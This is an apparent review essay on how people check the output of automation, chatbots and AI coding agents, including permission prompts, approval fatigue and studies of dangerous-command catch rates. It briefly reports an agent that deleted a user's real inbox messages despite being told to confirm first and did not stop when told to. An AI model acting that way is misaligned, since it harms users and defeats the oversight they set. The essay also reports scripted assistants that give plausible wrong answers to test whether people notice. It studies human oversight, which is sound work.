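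People who rely on an algorithm's advice more than a person's may still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm that used 314 people's estimates. Participants would have been most accurate if they had moved their own estimates halfway toward the person's and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way toward the person's and 34% of the way toward the algorithm's. This fits the previous section's finding that people judging one case at a time tend to rely too little on automated advice.

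### Trusting is different from checking

None of these experiments measured whether people check output. Participants decided whose forecast to use or how closely to follow it, but they could not look up the answer before deciding. In ordinary work, a person might prefer a spreadsheet to a colleague's mental arithmetic and still check the figures.

Trust seems to affect how much work people hand over, perhaps more so with machines. In *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), people ran a simulated industrial process with either an automated or a human partner. Trust was related to how people divided the work in the same way with both partners, but less strongly with the human one. A change in trust might therefore affect how people supervise a machine more than how they supervise a colleague.

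Trust in a machine and trust in a person also depend on different things. Pearson and colleagues (2016) gave 126 people conflicting advice from a person and an automated tool about the safest route for a military convoy. Trust in the tool fell as the workload rose, while trust in the person rose with the perceived risk. Less trust in a machine doesn't necessarily mean more checking, since busy people may not have time to act on their doubts. People monitoring automation generally catch fewer of its failures when they are busy.

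Algorithm aversion may also apply less well to everyday work because Dietvorst's participants learned the true result after every forecast, so they couldn't miss the model's errors. People at work often don't learn about the errors they miss, so their high initial expectations may persist.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied a machine that made errors nobody pointed out. Students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurry except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board a student uncovered and how long that took.

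The analysis covered 42 students. Cymek and colleagues don't give the size of each group, but the averages they report fit 22 students working alone and 20 working after a robot arm called Panda. Students in the robot group saw red marks on the defects Panda had supposedly found, but the robot only appeared to inspect the boards, and the researchers had chosen the marks in advance. In the first three blocks of 80 pictures, all 72 defects were marked. In the last block, 19 were marked and five were not.

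Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board and spent similar amounts of time on it. They also reported similar effort, and both said they felt responsible for the task. But students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects that the robot missed (about 85%), while those working after the robot found 3.3 (about 66%).

Cymek and colleagues suggest that people paired with the robot kept up the physical routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They compare this with an earlier experiment in which people opened the information that would have exposed an automated system's error, but didn't notice the error and couldn't say afterwards what the information was. If they are right, records of clicks and time spent can make checking look more thorough than it is.

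The students might also have noticed some of the defects and dismissed them. After 72 correct marks, a student who saw a faint, unmarked scratch could reasonably have concluded that it was harmless. The student would then have been applying a stricter criterion for what counts as a defect, rather than paying less attention. False alarm rates would help distinguish the two explanations, but Cymek and colleagues don't report them.

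The result needs repeating with more people and more than five missed defects. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

The robot was useful even though its partners seemed less attentive. Assuming students left its correct marks in place, the robot and student together missed an average of 1.7 of the 96 defects, compared with about 19 for a student working alone. The pair would have missed about 0.8 if the robot's partners had been as good at finding its misses as the students working alone, so the apparent loss of attention roughly doubled the number of defects that got through.

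### Inspecting after a person

People may put less effort into a task when they share it with others, which psychologists call social loafing. For example, people pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. Loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, or when a partner is doing well enough that extra effort seems pointless. A reliable machine could have the same effect as a capable partner, so the robot result may have little to do with the partner being a machine.

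*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a similar experiment with human partners. Participants looked for the letter E in noisy images, a simplified version of reading mammograms. The second inspectors saw marks that they thought another person had made but that again followed a script. The marks were perfect for three blocks and then stopped.

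| | After a robot (2023) | After a person (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the partner marked in the first three blocks | 72 of 72 | 27 of 27 |
| Targets the partner marked in the last block | 19 of 24 | 0 of 9 |
| Share of the unmarked targets found by people working alone | 85% | 36% |
| Share found by the second inspector | 66% | 34% |

The second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone. They spent less time on each image than the first inspectors (7.0 seconds compared with 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6 seconds). They averaged 0.4 false alarms over the whole experiment, compared with 1.6 for people working alone and 3.8 for first inspectors. Seeing a good partner's marks may have made them more reluctant to add their own.

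The kind of partner may not explain why people seem to have become less attentive after a robot but not after a person. The human partner's marks disappeared completely in the last block, which was much easier to notice than a few omissions. The second inspectors searched slightly more of each image in that block, and Cymek thinks the partner's misses probably caused this. The robot went on marking most defects, so its partners had little reason to suspect that it was missing others. The letter task was also much harder.

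Other experiments have found clear declines in checking within human teams. In one that Cymek describes, people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who could see a very reliable colleague's verdicts checked much less and missed more defects, while those who couldn't see them kept up their effort. In another study, the second person to review a document spent less time on it and missed more errors when the first reviewer was very reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

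People also check other people's work less if it is visible and usually right, so these results are evidence against the idea that people are uniquely careless with machines.

The most direct comparison of human and robot partners is a 2020 experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, which Cymek and colleagues summarise. Participants filled gift bags with coloured cotton balls, once alone and once with either a human or a robot partner. They filled as many bags and made as few mistakes with a partner as without one. Those with a robot reported the least effort, but this was only a trend. The task didn't involve checking the partner's work, so the experiment can't show whether people would have checked a robot's work less than a person's.

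A better experiment would give people either a human or a machine partner with the same record, have both make the same visible errors, and count how often people checked before and after those errors. Dietvorst's results suggest that checks on the machine would increase more. None of the experiments described here made this comparison, so it remains unclear whether people check machines less than they check equally reliable people, or how any gap changes with experience.

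### Chatbots that seem human

If people forgive other people more easily than machines, they might also keep trusting a machine for longer after a mistake if it seems human. Some experiments suggest this. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which people were more forgiving of a chatbot's errors when it seemed more human. It also cites a 2025 study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its advice was worse. But another study found that warmth didn't make people more willing to accept a chatbot. People who forgive a chatbot for a wrong answer may also still check its next one.

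Yazan and colleagues measured checking directly in an experiment they released in May 2026. They gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the six answers were wrong. One group's chatbot was neutral. The other group's used emojis, called each question amazing and offered to keep exploring the topic. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

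Overall, 87% of participants checked in at least one of these ways. This includes people who only sent more messages to the chatbot that gave them the answer, which is a weak check because it might repeat its mistake. About 28% of participants never opened an outside source.

The chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on how often people checked, but it did affect their final choices. When participants saw a wrong answer, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that a warm style increases overreliance without people noticing.

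However, warmth increased agreement with correct answers almost as much as with incorrect ones, though this narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The effect across all answers was not significant either (p = 0.077). The simplest reading is that a friendly tone makes people slightly less willing to object to what the chatbot tells them, whether it is right or wrong. In signal detection terms, that would be a stricter criterion for objecting, with no clear change in sensitivity. People rated even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, at 4.8 out of 7, so the effect might have been larger if the comparison had been with a colder one.

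### Checking as a personal habit

How often people checked depended much more on the person than on the chatbot's style. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary website for every question and 63 never opened one. People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, so suspicion of a particular answer can't explain much of their checking, which looks more like a fixed habit.

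Checking also helped less than one might expect. Participants who visited a larger number of ordinary websites didn't tend to score higher, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately picked wrong answers that appeared often in search results. For instance, when asked which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror, the chatbot wrongly answered Asian elephants, and several websites made the same mistake. A participant who checked carefully could therefore become more confident in a wrong answer.

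People who consulted other AI tools scored higher. But individual participants did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. The higher scores may therefore come from the kind of person who uses several AI tools rather than from the tools themselves.

In the same study, regular chatbot users trusted chatbots more (r = 0.33) and knew more about the technology (r = 0.41). People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open outside sources. Those who knew more about the technology didn't check significantly more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Frequent users might therefore check less often but be better at judging what they find.

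These are correlations, and Yazan and colleagues asked about trust only after the task. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in several errors would naturally report less trust, so checking may have lowered trust rather than low trust leading to more checking. The experiment took participants about 20 minutes on average, which is too short to show whether habits change over months. Their use of outside sources didn't decline from the first question to the last, although they sent the chatbot fewer messages.

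### Both kinds of checking together

Everyone in the warm chatbot experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the experiment couldn't show whether warmth also makes people less likely to ask if they are talking to a person or a machine. None of the studies described so far tracks both how often people ask this and how often they check a system's output, in the same people over time. A humanlike system might weaken both habits or only one.

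These studies also don't compare how carefully people check human-written and AI-written work of equal quality. Logg and colleagues came closest by putting different labels on identical advice, but they measured how far people followed it. The same method would work for checking. An employer could give staff a stream of reports with the same planted errors, randomly label each report as written by a person or by an AI, and leave some unlabeled. Over several months, researchers could see whether checking changed faster for one kind of report than for another.

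The unlabelled reports would be especially informative, because people tend to respond to a message with no information about its author as if a person had written it. They may check an unlabelled AI report as they would a colleague's, even if they are cautious with reports they know came from a machine.

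## Checking chatbot answers over repeated use

People who use a chatbot repeatedly learn how much time it saves and may learn how often it is right. Either could lead them to check its answers less. Some researchers have recorded what people opened or watched, and others have asked people how much they check. Self-reports are weaker evidence because people may best remember the times they were careful, or give the answer that sounds responsible. Only six of the 18 studies in the review by Blanchard and colleagues examined verification.

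### A helpful assistant that starts giving wrong answers

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, recorded checking within a single session. They had 917 people in the United States and Britain answer questions about videos over three rounds. Each round covered one topic (the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games or the loss of the Titan submersible) and had three questions and three videos. The videos lasted under a minute for some participants and one to five minutes for others.

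About a third of the participants had only the videos. The rest could also question an AI assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had access to the same videos. The assistant was helpful throughout for half of these people. For the other half, it was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible wrong answers to nearly every question in the third. The researchers logged what people played and counted a passage as watched if someone had played more than half of it.

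People relied on the assistant more as the rounds went on. Between the first round and the third, the share of people who asked it and answered without watching the relevant passage rose by about 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. The share who watched the passage and never asked the assistant fell by about 10 points for short videos and 6 for long ones.

Some people asked the assistant and then watched the passage that contained the answer, which is the closest thing in the study to a check. They did this more often when the assistant was giving wrong answers.

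| Asked the assistant, then watched the passage | Helpful assistant | Deceiving assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 7.9% | 15.7% |
| Long videos | 9.9% | 13.8% |

These figures compare the two assistants, so they don't show that checking rose from one round to the next. Over the session, people more often answered by asking the assistant and moving on. When the answers became false, some evidently looked wrong enough that a minority of people went back to the video. So people can lose the habit of checking and still check when something makes them suspicious.

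The time people took also suggests that some became suspicious. In the third round, people with the helpful assistant finished 15% faster than those with no assistant on short videos and 37% faster on long ones. People with the deceiving assistant were 1.5% slower than those with no assistant on short videos and only 24% faster on long ones.

The extra checking didn't protect most people. Among those who hadn't watched the relevant passage, only about 20% of answers were right with the deceiving assistant, around 30 points lower than with no assistant. People who hadn't watched the passage gave 45% of the answers for short videos and 60% for long ones, so their wrong answers made up roughly a third to a half of all answers in that round. Among people who had watched it, accuracy fell by only 9 points for short videos and 5 for long ones. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 with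 either assistant or none.

Relying on the assistant had made sense while it was still helpful. It raised the accuracy of people who skipped the passage by 27 to 35 points. They had little to lose from a wrong answer, and checking an answer could mean watching several minutes of video.

Møller and colleagues attribute the later errors to trust that people had built up during the helpful rounds. But no group had a deceiving assistant from the start, so the study can't show whether the two helpful rounds made people easier to fool. People could also have asked without watching more often because they had become familiar with the software or wanted to finish. The figures for the helpful assistant seem to combine all three rounds, while the deceiving assistant appeared only in the last, so part of the difference in checking might be due to the round.

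### How far evidence moves beliefs

A person who expects an AI to be wrong has more reason to check it, so it matters how quickly people revise that expectation. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 American adults do ten trials of each of three tasks. The scripted AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

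The researchers compared these reports with what Bayes' rule recommends:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of outcomes seen so far, and n is the number of earlier answers the person's starting belief counts for. To estimate n, the researchers asked people beforehand how much a single right or wrong answer would change their minds. If someone starts out 70% confident that the AI will be right and n is 10, one wrong answer should lower that confidence by 0.70/11, or about 6 percentage points. On average, people changed their beliefs about half as much as they should have under the rule.

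In August 2026 the same researchers published a reanalysis, *The Belief Update Gate*, which found that this average combines many reports that didn't change with fewer that changed by about as much as Bayes' rule recommends. People left their reported belief exactly where it was after 67.3% of trials. The slope, which would be 1 if people followed Bayes' rule, was 0.494 across all reports but 0.949 among those that changed.

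Even so, people may not always have learned well when they did learn. Someone who leaves the slider at 70 through three wrong answers and then drops it to 55 has responded to three trials at once, but the analysis compares that drop with the evidence from one. People may also have left the slider where it was when their opinion changed only slightly. The Bayesian standard is also partly assumed, because the researchers set n to 10 in the 216 of 720 blocks of trials where people's answers gave no usable estimate of it.

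Participants changed their reported estimates of the AI's accuracy more often when the outcome was surprising, and less often when they already thought highly of the AI. They changed their estimates on about 37% of the first three trials of a task and on 29% to 33% of later ones. The rate may have dropped because beliefs settled early or because people got tired of using the slider. On average, participants who never moved the slider ended up about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, and the others ended up 21 points away.

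The more accurate people thought the AI was, the more often they let it answer. The paper is inconsistent about self-confidence. According to its abstract, confident people delegated less even when their beliefs about the AI were the same, but according to its introduction, self-confidence no longer predicted delegation once beliefs were taken into account.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 to 4 points higher. So a person who had just seen the AI do well with pictures would begin the grammar task with too much faith in it. Something similar could happen to people who use one chatbot for many purposes.

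As in the forecasting experiments described earlier, participants couldn't look up an answer before deciding, and they learned the correct answer after every trial, whether or not they had delegated. If beliefs often don't change under those conditions, they may be even slower to change when people don't notice a chatbot's mistakes.

### Whether trust reduces checking

Research on automation has long assumed that people who trust a system more will check it less. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, questions this for everyday chatbot use. The survey covered 153 people, mostly young students in computing and engineering, two-thirds of whom used a chatbot every day. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and said whether they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between trust and double-checking was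 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17).

Pyae concludes that frequent users routinely check answers, even when they trust the system. About 67% agreed that they double-check, and only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. More said they always verify facts (68%) or numbers (52%) than creative ideas (37%).

The correlation of 0.01 is weaker evidence that trust and checking are unrelated than it appears, because five participants gave the same rating to all ten items. Someone who agrees with every item scores high on both trust and checking, which hides any tendency for trusting people to check less. Without those five participants, the correlation was −0.12. This is not significantly different from zero, but the interval (−0.28 to 0.04) allows for a modest negative link.

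Measuring each attitude with one question adds noise, which also pulls correlations toward zero. If each question had a reliability of 0.6, which is only a guess, a true correlation of −0.20 would show up as −0.12.

A survey taken at one moment could also miss an effect of trust on checking. People who check a chatbot's answers and find them right may come to trust it more. This would create a positive link between checking and trust, which would cancel out a tendency for people who trust it to check less. General trust may also be the wrong thing to ask about, since a person can trust a chatbot with recipes and still look up its statistics.

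Other evidence supports the traditional view. A survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, which O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) summarise in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, found that people who were more confident in an AI tool scrutinised its output less. This was also self-reported, but the warm chatbot experiment recorded the pages people opened. In that experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open outside sources, though checking may have affected their trust. Together, these results make a weak negative link between trust and checking more likely than no link.

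Surveys probably overstate how much people check. In the video study, people with an assistant answered 42% of the questions by asking it without opening any video. The tasks and participants were different, so this doesn't prove that Pyae's respondents were exaggerating, but the result would be surprising if two-thirds of users routinely double-checked.

### Who answers for the check

Le and Kunz argue in *When humans stop thinking* (2026) that people neglect to check AI output mainly because nobody holds them accountable for checking it. They ran six experiments with 1,370 participants in total, including 160 retail workers.

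In the first experiment, participants imagined working for a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothes shop. Two posts were accurate, and two contradicted information that participants had already read. One of these said the shop never closed, and the other promised free shipping on every order. Half the participants were told to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The other half were told to do a basic check, after which the posts could go straight to the client.

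Participants accepted or rejected each post and rated their own complacency, which Le and Kunz define as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output. The next two experiments used the same approach with a customer feedback report and a car dealer's email, and the fourth used a refund request. The table shows how much complacency rose for each one-point drop in how accountable people felt, and how much the odds of accepting an error rose with each point of complacency.

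| Experiment | Participants | Rise in complacency per point of lower accountability | Odds of accepting an error, per point of complacency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop posts | 200 | 0.30 | × 1.75 and × 1.60 |
| Feedback report | 160 | 0.20 | × 1.70 |
| Dealer's email | 239 | 0.29 | × 1.40 |
| Refund request | 279 | 0.16 | Different outcome used |

If a participant had a 40% chance of accepting the post about opening hours, one more point of complacency would raise that chance to about 54%. Accountability had a much smaller effect. It had no significant direct relationship with accepting errors, and a one-point drop in accountability raised the odds of accepting an error by only about 10% to 17% through its effect on complacency.

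The analyses also appear to use how accountable people felt, rather than which instructions they received. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the feelings, so conscientious people may feel more accountable and also check more, regardless of the instructions. In the first experiment, the two sets of instructions barely changed how accountable people felt (6.07 compared with 5.63). At 0.30 per point of accountability, this would shift complacency by only about 0.13 points. In the car dealer experiment, the instructions made a far bigger difference (6.32 compared with 3.56), which would imply a shift of about 0.8 points.

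Kunz and Le's results don't establish that a lack of accountability, rather than overconfidence in AI, is the primary driver of complacency, although they say it is in their summary for the service research network SERVSIG. The car dealer experiment compared complacency with overreliance, meaning deference to an AI that people think is more expert than they are. Feeling less accountable was linked to complacency and not to overreliance, but the difference between the two routes to accepting errors was not statistically significant. In the refund experiment, overreliance predicted complacency more strongly than low accountability did (0.29 compared with 0.16 per point).

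Pressure seemed to strengthen the link between low accountability and complacency. In the refund experiment, the link was clear only when the refund procedure was complicated and participants had other urgent tasks, at 0.37 per point. In the other three combinations, it was between 0 and 0.14 and not significant. This fits the older finding that people monitor automation less when they are busy.

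The last two experiments involved scheduling appointments and settling a warranty claim. Complacent participants were even less willing to oversee the AI's output when their work was interdependent with other people's, perhaps because they expected someone else to catch the mistakes. Complacency was less likely to lead to errors when the employer judged people on results than on following the right steps. Kunz and Le suggest that completing a procedure can give people a false sense of having been thorough.

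Each participant in the six experiments faced only one imagined scenario, so the results can't show whether complacency grows with repeated use. The experiments also didn't record whether participants checked the posts. Le and Kunz treat accepting a wrong post as a sign that someone deliberately skipped the check, but a person could have read the post carefully and missed the mistake. In the first experiment, complacent people accepted more of the wrong posts but not significantly more of the right ones. This suggests poorer attention, because it looks like lower sensitivity, in signal detection terms, rather than a general readiness to approve. However, four posts are too few to be sure.

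### Researchers who program with AI

Scientists who write their own code have plenty to lose from an undetected error, since coding mistakes have forced journals to retract published findings. O'Brien and colleagues collected 527 written accounts from researchers who program, nearly all at American universities. Each described one task for which the person had used an AI tool and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. In the 506 accounts with enough detail to classify, these were the checks people mentioned:

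| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

Running code shows whether it crashes, but code that doesn't crash can still be wrong. For example, a script that merges two tables of patients might silently drop everyone who appears in only one of them. Some people guarded against this by running the code on a small invented dataset for which they already knew the answer.

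To some extent, people chose checks that suited the task. In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, they mentioned only running the code, which is more defensible when the aim is to remove an error message. Researchers doing mathematical work usually combined several checks. For graphs, some thought looking at the picture was enough, and one said they would probably accept a graph immediately.

These are self-reports about single episodes, and people may have left out checks that seemed too obvious to mention. The figure for automated tests is low given that 28.7% of the same group said they regularly used unit tests (small automated checks of parts of a program) in their work. But the two questions were different, so the gap doesn't show that people test AI-written code less than their own.

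The number of checks people reported was unrelated to their years of programming experience. This doesn't directly measure the effect of exposure to AI, since an experienced programmer may be new to chatbots. One respondent described checking less as a project went on. The longer and more complicated the code got, "the less I read it", this person wrote, and the more they just ran it to see what happened. This is only one account, but it suggests that people might check less as the work gets harder to check.

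Researchers' confidence in their judgement of the AI's output was also unrelated to how many checks they reported (r = 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (r = 0.33) and in their ability to do the task without it (r = 0.30). Feeling sure of an answer is therefore a poor sign that someone has checked it, as in the video study.

The accounts date from the summer of 2025, when most of these researchers used ChatGPT as their main tool and only a handful used coding agents such as Claude Code. People who pasted code from a chatbot had to run it themselves, but an agent can run the code and fix the errors on its own. Running the code, the most common check in the table, therefore no longer requires a person.

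### Weeks and months

Surveys of experienced users can't show whether those people used to check more. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes a study in which Rani and colleagues (2026) followed the same people for four weeks. Talking to an AI improved people's judgements of claims at the time, but over the four weeks they became less accurate at judging new claims without it. The study had no comparison group, so the decline may have had nothing to do with the AI. The decline was also in unaided accuracy, and people who have become worse at judging claims might still check an AI's answers as often as before.

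Trattner proposes a model of how checking an assistant's answers might be connected to people's later ability to judge claims by themselves. The model is a hypothesis, so far based on earlier research and computer simulations, with no new data from people. In the model, each check strengthens people's memory of the rule they used to judge the evidence, and that memory fades between uses. People check less when an assistant seems reliable, so one that is always right could leave them worse at judging claims alone than one they know to be fallible.

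In the model, people combine what they have heard about an assistant with what they see:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + correct verdicts seen) / (k + verdicts seen)

Here k is the number of verdicts that would carry as much weight with that person as the stated reliability. Suppose people read that an assistant is right 80% of the time, and k is 10. After 24 correct verdicts in a row, they will think it is right about 94% of the time, since (8 + 24)/34 is 0.94. So if people's experience doesn't confirm a warning, they gradually give it less weight and check less, much as the shop manager did in the cost-benefit model.

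Trattner's main proposed test would vary what people believe about the assistant and whether they can copy its answer. Everyone would judge claims with an assistant that is in fact always right, then read a correct explanation from another source. Half would be told that the assistant never errs, and half that it sometimes does.

One of the claims might be that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, when the only trial involved trained athletes. The assistant would correctly say that the evidence is insufficient. Some participants would only give a verdict, which they could copy from the assistant. Others would have to choose which change to the trial would alter the verdict, and to do that they would have to compare the people in the trial with the people in the claim. Months later, everyone would judge new claims without the assistant.

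Trattner predicts that doubting the assistant will improve later judgement among people who could copy its verdict, because more of them will check. Doubt should make no difference among people who had to check anyway. If it helps them too, it must also work in some other way, perhaps by making people read the evidence more closely.

Additional groups would use an assistant that actually makes mistakes, which should keep people doubtful for longer than a warning alone. Another group would do a task that takes as long as the harder question but requires no check. If that group also improved, the benefit would seem to come from effort in general.

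In the simulations, simulated people who could copy the verdict checked 16% of claims when they believed the assistant was always right, 40% when they had only heard that it made mistakes, and 57% when it actually made them. These percentages follow from Trattner's assumptions and are not estimates of what real people do. A test with real people would need about 530 per group to rule out a difference of two percentage points in later accuracy. It would also need to record whether they opened the relevant evidence and how long they spent on it, because they could answer correctly by copying.

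The theory covers only practice in which a correct explanation follows every answer. Most chatbot users get no such explanation, and Trattner excludes everyday use from the theory.

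## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent can do harm directly, because it runs commands, edits files and uses online services on the user's behalf, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it. Many agents therefore stop and ask for permission, so the user can check an action before it happens. Users may stop paying attention to these requests after answering many of them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers.

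### What the person sees

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several settings for Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user sees the proposed command and can allow or refuse it. With some prompts, the user can also choose to allow it and not be asked about later ones. In plan mode, the agent first writes out the changes it intends to make, and the user approves the plan or asks for revisions.

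In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Four of them relied on frequent permission prompts at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, worked in a remote browser and gave users no chance to approve or refuse what it did there.

An approval prompt usually shows the command but not what it will do. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for anyone to judge the request.

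Some harmful actions also leave no trace in the code for a later review to find. An agent may read a password file or delete a database and still produce good code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, which was not a significant difference.

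### More automatic approval, more interruptions

The best evidence on long-term use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed records of people who had started using Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

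These figures could mean that people check less as they get used to the agent. Experienced users stopped approving every action, and they still interrupted only about 9% of turns. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, new users seldom interrupt because they can refuse an action when prompted.

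The switch to automatic approval probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If the share of automatic sessions rose from 20% to 40% but behaviour within each kind of session stayed the same, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and only 1% in the others to raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%. This assumes that both kinds of session had the same number of turns. Such a gap is possible but seems too large. More likely, experienced users also interrupted more within at least one kind of session, perhaps because they were watching more closely. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may also have been doing harder tasks, which need more human input.

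More interruptions don't necessarily mean better protection against harmful actions. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by their cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users wanted to take the next step themselves. A correction could include stopping a dangerous command, but the categories don't show how often that happened. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, while 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

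The same survey gives some support to the idea that oversight weakens. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom used more safeguards or looked harder at the remaining requests to make up for it. Greater freedom in a given kind of work went with less careful approval in 48 of the 77 combinations of work and action they tested. However, 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and Wu and colleagues didn't measure how closely they watched.

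Some people also report becoming less careful over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Giving little thought to harmless requests, such as reading a file, may be a sensible way to save attention for riskier ones. The habit becomes a problem if it carries over to dangerous requests, and self-reports can't show whether it does.

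### What would settle it

A decisive study would measure how many harmful actions people stop, by whatever means. Researchers could show new and experienced users simulated harmful actions, some while the users approved each step and some while the agent ran freely. If experienced users who let the agent run stopped as many as new users who approved each step, only their method of checking would have changed. If they stopped fewer, their oversight would have weakened. The study would also need harmless actions for comparison.

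Following the same people over time would be better still. Reaching 750 sessions in the roughly five months that Anthropic's study could cover takes about five sessions a day, so the most experienced users were unusually heavy users. They may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. Claude Code also asked about each action by default at the time, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet.

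An interruption is also useful only if it comes before the damage. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Such cases may be rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible, but for those, a prompt beforehand protects the user in a way that a later interruption can't.

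### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence of this, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who refused only that one would approve 99.9%. The 97% also excludes the quarter of interactive sessions in which users had turned the prompts off.

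Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were still paying attention to some of what the agent showed them. But rejecting a plan usually means asking for changes, and users can want changes to a safe plan. The difference between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't show how much better people are at noticing danger in a plan.

The report's experiment is more informative because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

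Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Here is what that fall would mean for 1,000 dangerous commands:

| When the command appears | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 170 | 830 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 50 | 950 |

Another 120 dangerous commands would get through, but most dangerous commands would have got through anyway. Over the whole experiment, testers approved 864 in every 1,000, and they would have approved 830 if everyone had done as well as the early group. The decline within the session therefore accounts for only about 34 of the 864. Many testers may already have had the habit of clicking through, or may not have understood the command.

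Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late groups were made up of different people. Anthropic doesn't report the size of either group, but even with 100 testers in each, a gap this wide would probably not be due to chance. A more serious problem is that people who approve prompts quickly may get through more of them in a session. If so, the late group would include more people who had been careless from the start. Tiredness could also have contributed to the gap.

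Testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, so the real catch rate could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default in its product. A low human catch rate supported that change. This doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a reason for someone with no stake in the answer to repeat the experiment.

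### What the catch rate leaves out

The fall from 17% to 5% could reflect lower sensitivity (d'), a stricter criterion (c) or prompts that testers didn't read. Telling these apart requires the false alarm rate (here, the share of harmless commands that testers refused), which Anthropic doesn't report.

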